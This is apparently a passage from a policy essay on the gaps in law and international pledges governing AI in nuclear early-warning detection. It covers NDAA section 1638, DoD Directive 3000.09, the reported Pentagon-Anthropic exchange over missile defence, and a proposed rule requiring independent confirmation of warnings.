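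Responsibility for warning is also divided between commands. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* (October 2025), senators noted that STRATCOM was responsible for the integrity of the warning and assessment system, while US Space Command ran the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data. Correll, the nominee to succeed Cotton, promised "rigorous oversight" in his written answers, including certification and end-to-end testing. STRATCOM's promise about "informing" would therefore affect detection only if another command applied it to software that STRATCOM does not run.

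### What Congress wrote

Congress dealt with AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The text in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has two parts.

The first is a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and creates no duty. It lists ways AI might help, such as strengthening "the security of critical strategic communications and early warning networks". Read literally, this refers to protecting the networks, for example from hackers. It does not mention using AI to judge whether an attack is under way. Congress added that "particular care" was needed to keep AI from increasing the risk to the country's most critical strategic assets.

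The second part is a statement of policy. AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and Congress named three ways in which it might do so:

- through the functioning of weapons systems;
- through the validation of communications from command authorities;
- through the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

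Early warning is not on this list. All three items concern the weapons or the orders to use them. The second is about checking that an order is authentic, and the third applies only once the president has decided. Because the section does not define "nuclear safeguard", a lawyer might argue that the term includes confirmation by a second kind of sensor, but that would be a strained reading given the rest of the list.

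Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the section allows AI in early warning while keeping decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the provision, so its account is good evidence of what supporters wanted. It also calls the section the country's first policy on AI in NC3, although the Nuclear Posture Review had covered the subject two years earlier. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* goes further, saying the section directs that nuclear weapons remain under "meaningful human control", a phrase Congress did not use.

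Section 1638 is therefore narrower than STRATCOM's promise. It is also weak where it does apply, because Congress wrote "should" and provided no test, reporting requirement or penalty. The Pentagon could give an AI sole responsibility for detection without clearly violating the section.

### Promises by other governments

When President Biden met President Xi in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House. This was an important step for two rivals, but the promise does not cover detection. China could connect its new satellites and radars to a single program, remove the crew and still keep this promise, as long as its leaders chose whether to fire.

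Britain and France have made a broader commitment with the United States. In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three countries promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This commitment therefore covers detection to the same extent as Cotton's formula and has the same weakness. In its own policy on military AI, also from 2022, Britain promises only "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, a promise that does not mention warning. Britain also relies heavily on the American warning network, which includes the Fylingdales radar, so a British promise could not govern the software in Colorado.

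The broader wording has not spread easily. In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on responsible military AI for other countries to join. The declaration included the "informing and executing" promise. By November, dozens of countries had endorsed a revised version that omitted this nuclear clause.

Russia's position is less clear. The Post's story and *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) both list the United States, Britain, France and China as having promised human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither lists Russia, but that does not show that Russia has given up human control, since even Perimeter left the last step to an officer in a bunker.

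In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Well over 100 countries voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against. The resolution deals with these systems as well as the decision to fire, so it covers detection if command and control includes early warning. It does in American usage, but another government could define the term more narrowly. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the countries this one mainly concerns are free to ignore it.

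### When a sensor is part of a weapon

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person in the loop. Senior officials may accept a system that fires without approval if they think people have exercised enough judgment in designing it, setting its limits and switching it on.

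The directive does not cover a satellite that only reports missiles, because that satellite is not a weapon. This changes if the satellite's track goes to an interceptor that fires automatically, because the combination then selects and engages a target by itself. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes the related equipment the weapon needs to work. On that reading, engineers would also have to test the detection software, and officials would have to review it. A sensor that passes its track to a crew, who then choose whether to fire, would normally belong to a semi-autonomous system, which has lighter requirements.

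The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts some local defences against sudden or overwhelming attacks, such as a system that protects a staffed base from incoming missiles while an operator supervises it. A shield for the whole country is hard to describe as local defence. Lisa Porter expects Golden Dome to have nobody in the loop or on it, and that design would also lack the supervising operator. It would therefore probably need the full review, unless the deputy secretary of defense waived it for urgent military need.

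Suppose one program sends the same track to an interceptor and to the warning centre. The directive would require officials to examine how an error in the program might cause the interceptor to fire at nothing, but not how the same error might lead a president to believe the country was under nuclear attack, which could do far more harm. That second risk is left to the separate certification of warning systems, which Hays describes and Correll promised to oversee. Certification can test whether equipment performs as intended, so a machine that officials intended to work alone could pass.

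### The missile question in the Anthropic dispute

The lack of legal rules on detection became more important in early 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans.

This dispute included an exchange about a hypothetical missile attack, and the two sides disagree about what was said. Albergotti (2026) first reported the exchange for the news site Semafor in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Emil Michael had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help if its models could stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the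 attack. A company spokesman called this "patently false" and said every draft of its contract had allowed missile defence.

In the Post's account, a defence official described an intercontinental ballistic missile instead of hypersonic ones, and placed the meeting in January 2026 instead of early December. Both outlets confirm that the Pentagon complained about the exchange and that Anthropic denied the Pentagon's version, but neither could establish what Amodei said.

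Michael asked about shooting missiles down rather than detecting them. Anthropic's two restrictions would not clearly have applied to a model that only reported an attack, since it would be neither a weapon nor a tool for domestic surveillance. A contract that permitted "all lawful purposes" would not restrict such a model, because no American law clearly forbids relying on an AI alone for detection. The Post quoted officials as saying that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted those terms for unclassified work, and that xAI had also accepted them for classified systems.

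A defence secretary and a company's chief executive were setting the limits by bargaining, and their bargaining did not cover detection. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should write such rules instead. None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to use a general-purpose model for early warning.

### Older agreements about warning

Some older agreements between Washington and Moscow deal with detection, though not with AI. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, whenever this might create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date. A government can honour it only if someone learns that an object is unidentified, and operators might never learn this if a machine with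 sole responsibility reported only "attack" or "no attack".

A second agreement, from 1988, requires each side to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. These notices give a warning crew evidence that a sensor fault cannot corrupt. They do not help with an accidental launch. An attacker could also send a false notice, so a crew should not treat one as proof that a missile is harmless.

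At the end of 1999, when people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together at an air base in Colorado, using American warning data. The next year, the two countries agreed to build a permanent centre for this work in Moscow, but it never opened.

### Should detection have a rule of its own?

Higgins, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, sees the promises about launch decisions as a step in the right direction. But he thinks human control of the launch may not be enough to stop an AI's mistake from causing a disaster. He recommends that leaders never rely solely on AI for information and always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. He also wants warning systems to keep working without AI.

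Higgins also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. This would help less than a second kind of sensor, for the reasons Knight and Leveson's experiment showed. He offers his recommendations as good practice and does not propose a law.

A rule based on his first recommendation could forbid officers to describe an attack to the president as confirmed unless a second source, using a different kind of sensor and separate software, supported the report. They could still pass on the first report at once, marked as unconfirmed. If the second source was out of service, they would have to tell the president that too. Congress could begin by adding independent confirmation of warnings to the list in section 1638, but it would also have to replace "should" with a requirement and name someone to check compliance.

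One objection is that nobody could verify such a rule, which is a serious problem for a treaty. Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors can visit them, but an inspector who saw two displays in a warning centre could not tell whether one program controlled both. No government would hand over the software, because a rival could search it for ways to hide an attack. Even if one did, engineers could install a different version the day after the inspectors left.

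The objection is much weaker against a domestic law, because Congress has investigated American warning computers before. Hart and Goldwater traced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 through the network, and GAO's auditors found the missing power supply at Cheyenne Mountain. People with the right clearances could trace the two channels the same way today.

A government would also gain less by breaking this kind of promise than by breaking a limit on weapons. Secretly building extra missiles would make a country stronger. Secretly removing its second channel would save it some money and perhaps a few minutes, but would also make it more likely to start a war by mistake. Governments might therefore keep the promise even if nobody could verify it. But a government that feared a surprise attack might value those minutes highly, and its rivals could rely on its promise least during a crisis.

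The other objection is that a rule could block safer systems, depending on its wording. A ban on learned software could exclude the tools Agahi describes for spotting faulty sensors and ruling out false tracks. Requiring a person to approve every report could delay theatre warnings that save lives. Naming infrared satellites and radars as the two sources might discourage the Pentagon from developing a third, although Correll expects "non-traditional" sensors to make warnings more accurate. The confirmation rule avoids these problems because it does not restrict the software in either channel and applies only to what officers tell the president about a nuclear attack. Saltini and Pan's numerical limit on risk would give engineers even more freedom, but auditors would find it much harder to check than the separation of two channels.

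The hardest problem for a confirmation rule is that an enemy who reads it learns what to attack. If Russia knew that no American warning could count as confirmed without radar, it might destroy the radars first, hoping that the president would wait. The requirement to report a missing source reduces this danger, because a president who heard that the radars had stopped sending data during an apparent attack would have reason for concern even without confirmation. The president could also still act on an unconfirmed report. This weakens the rule as a safeguard, but the president would at least know that only one source had reported an attack.
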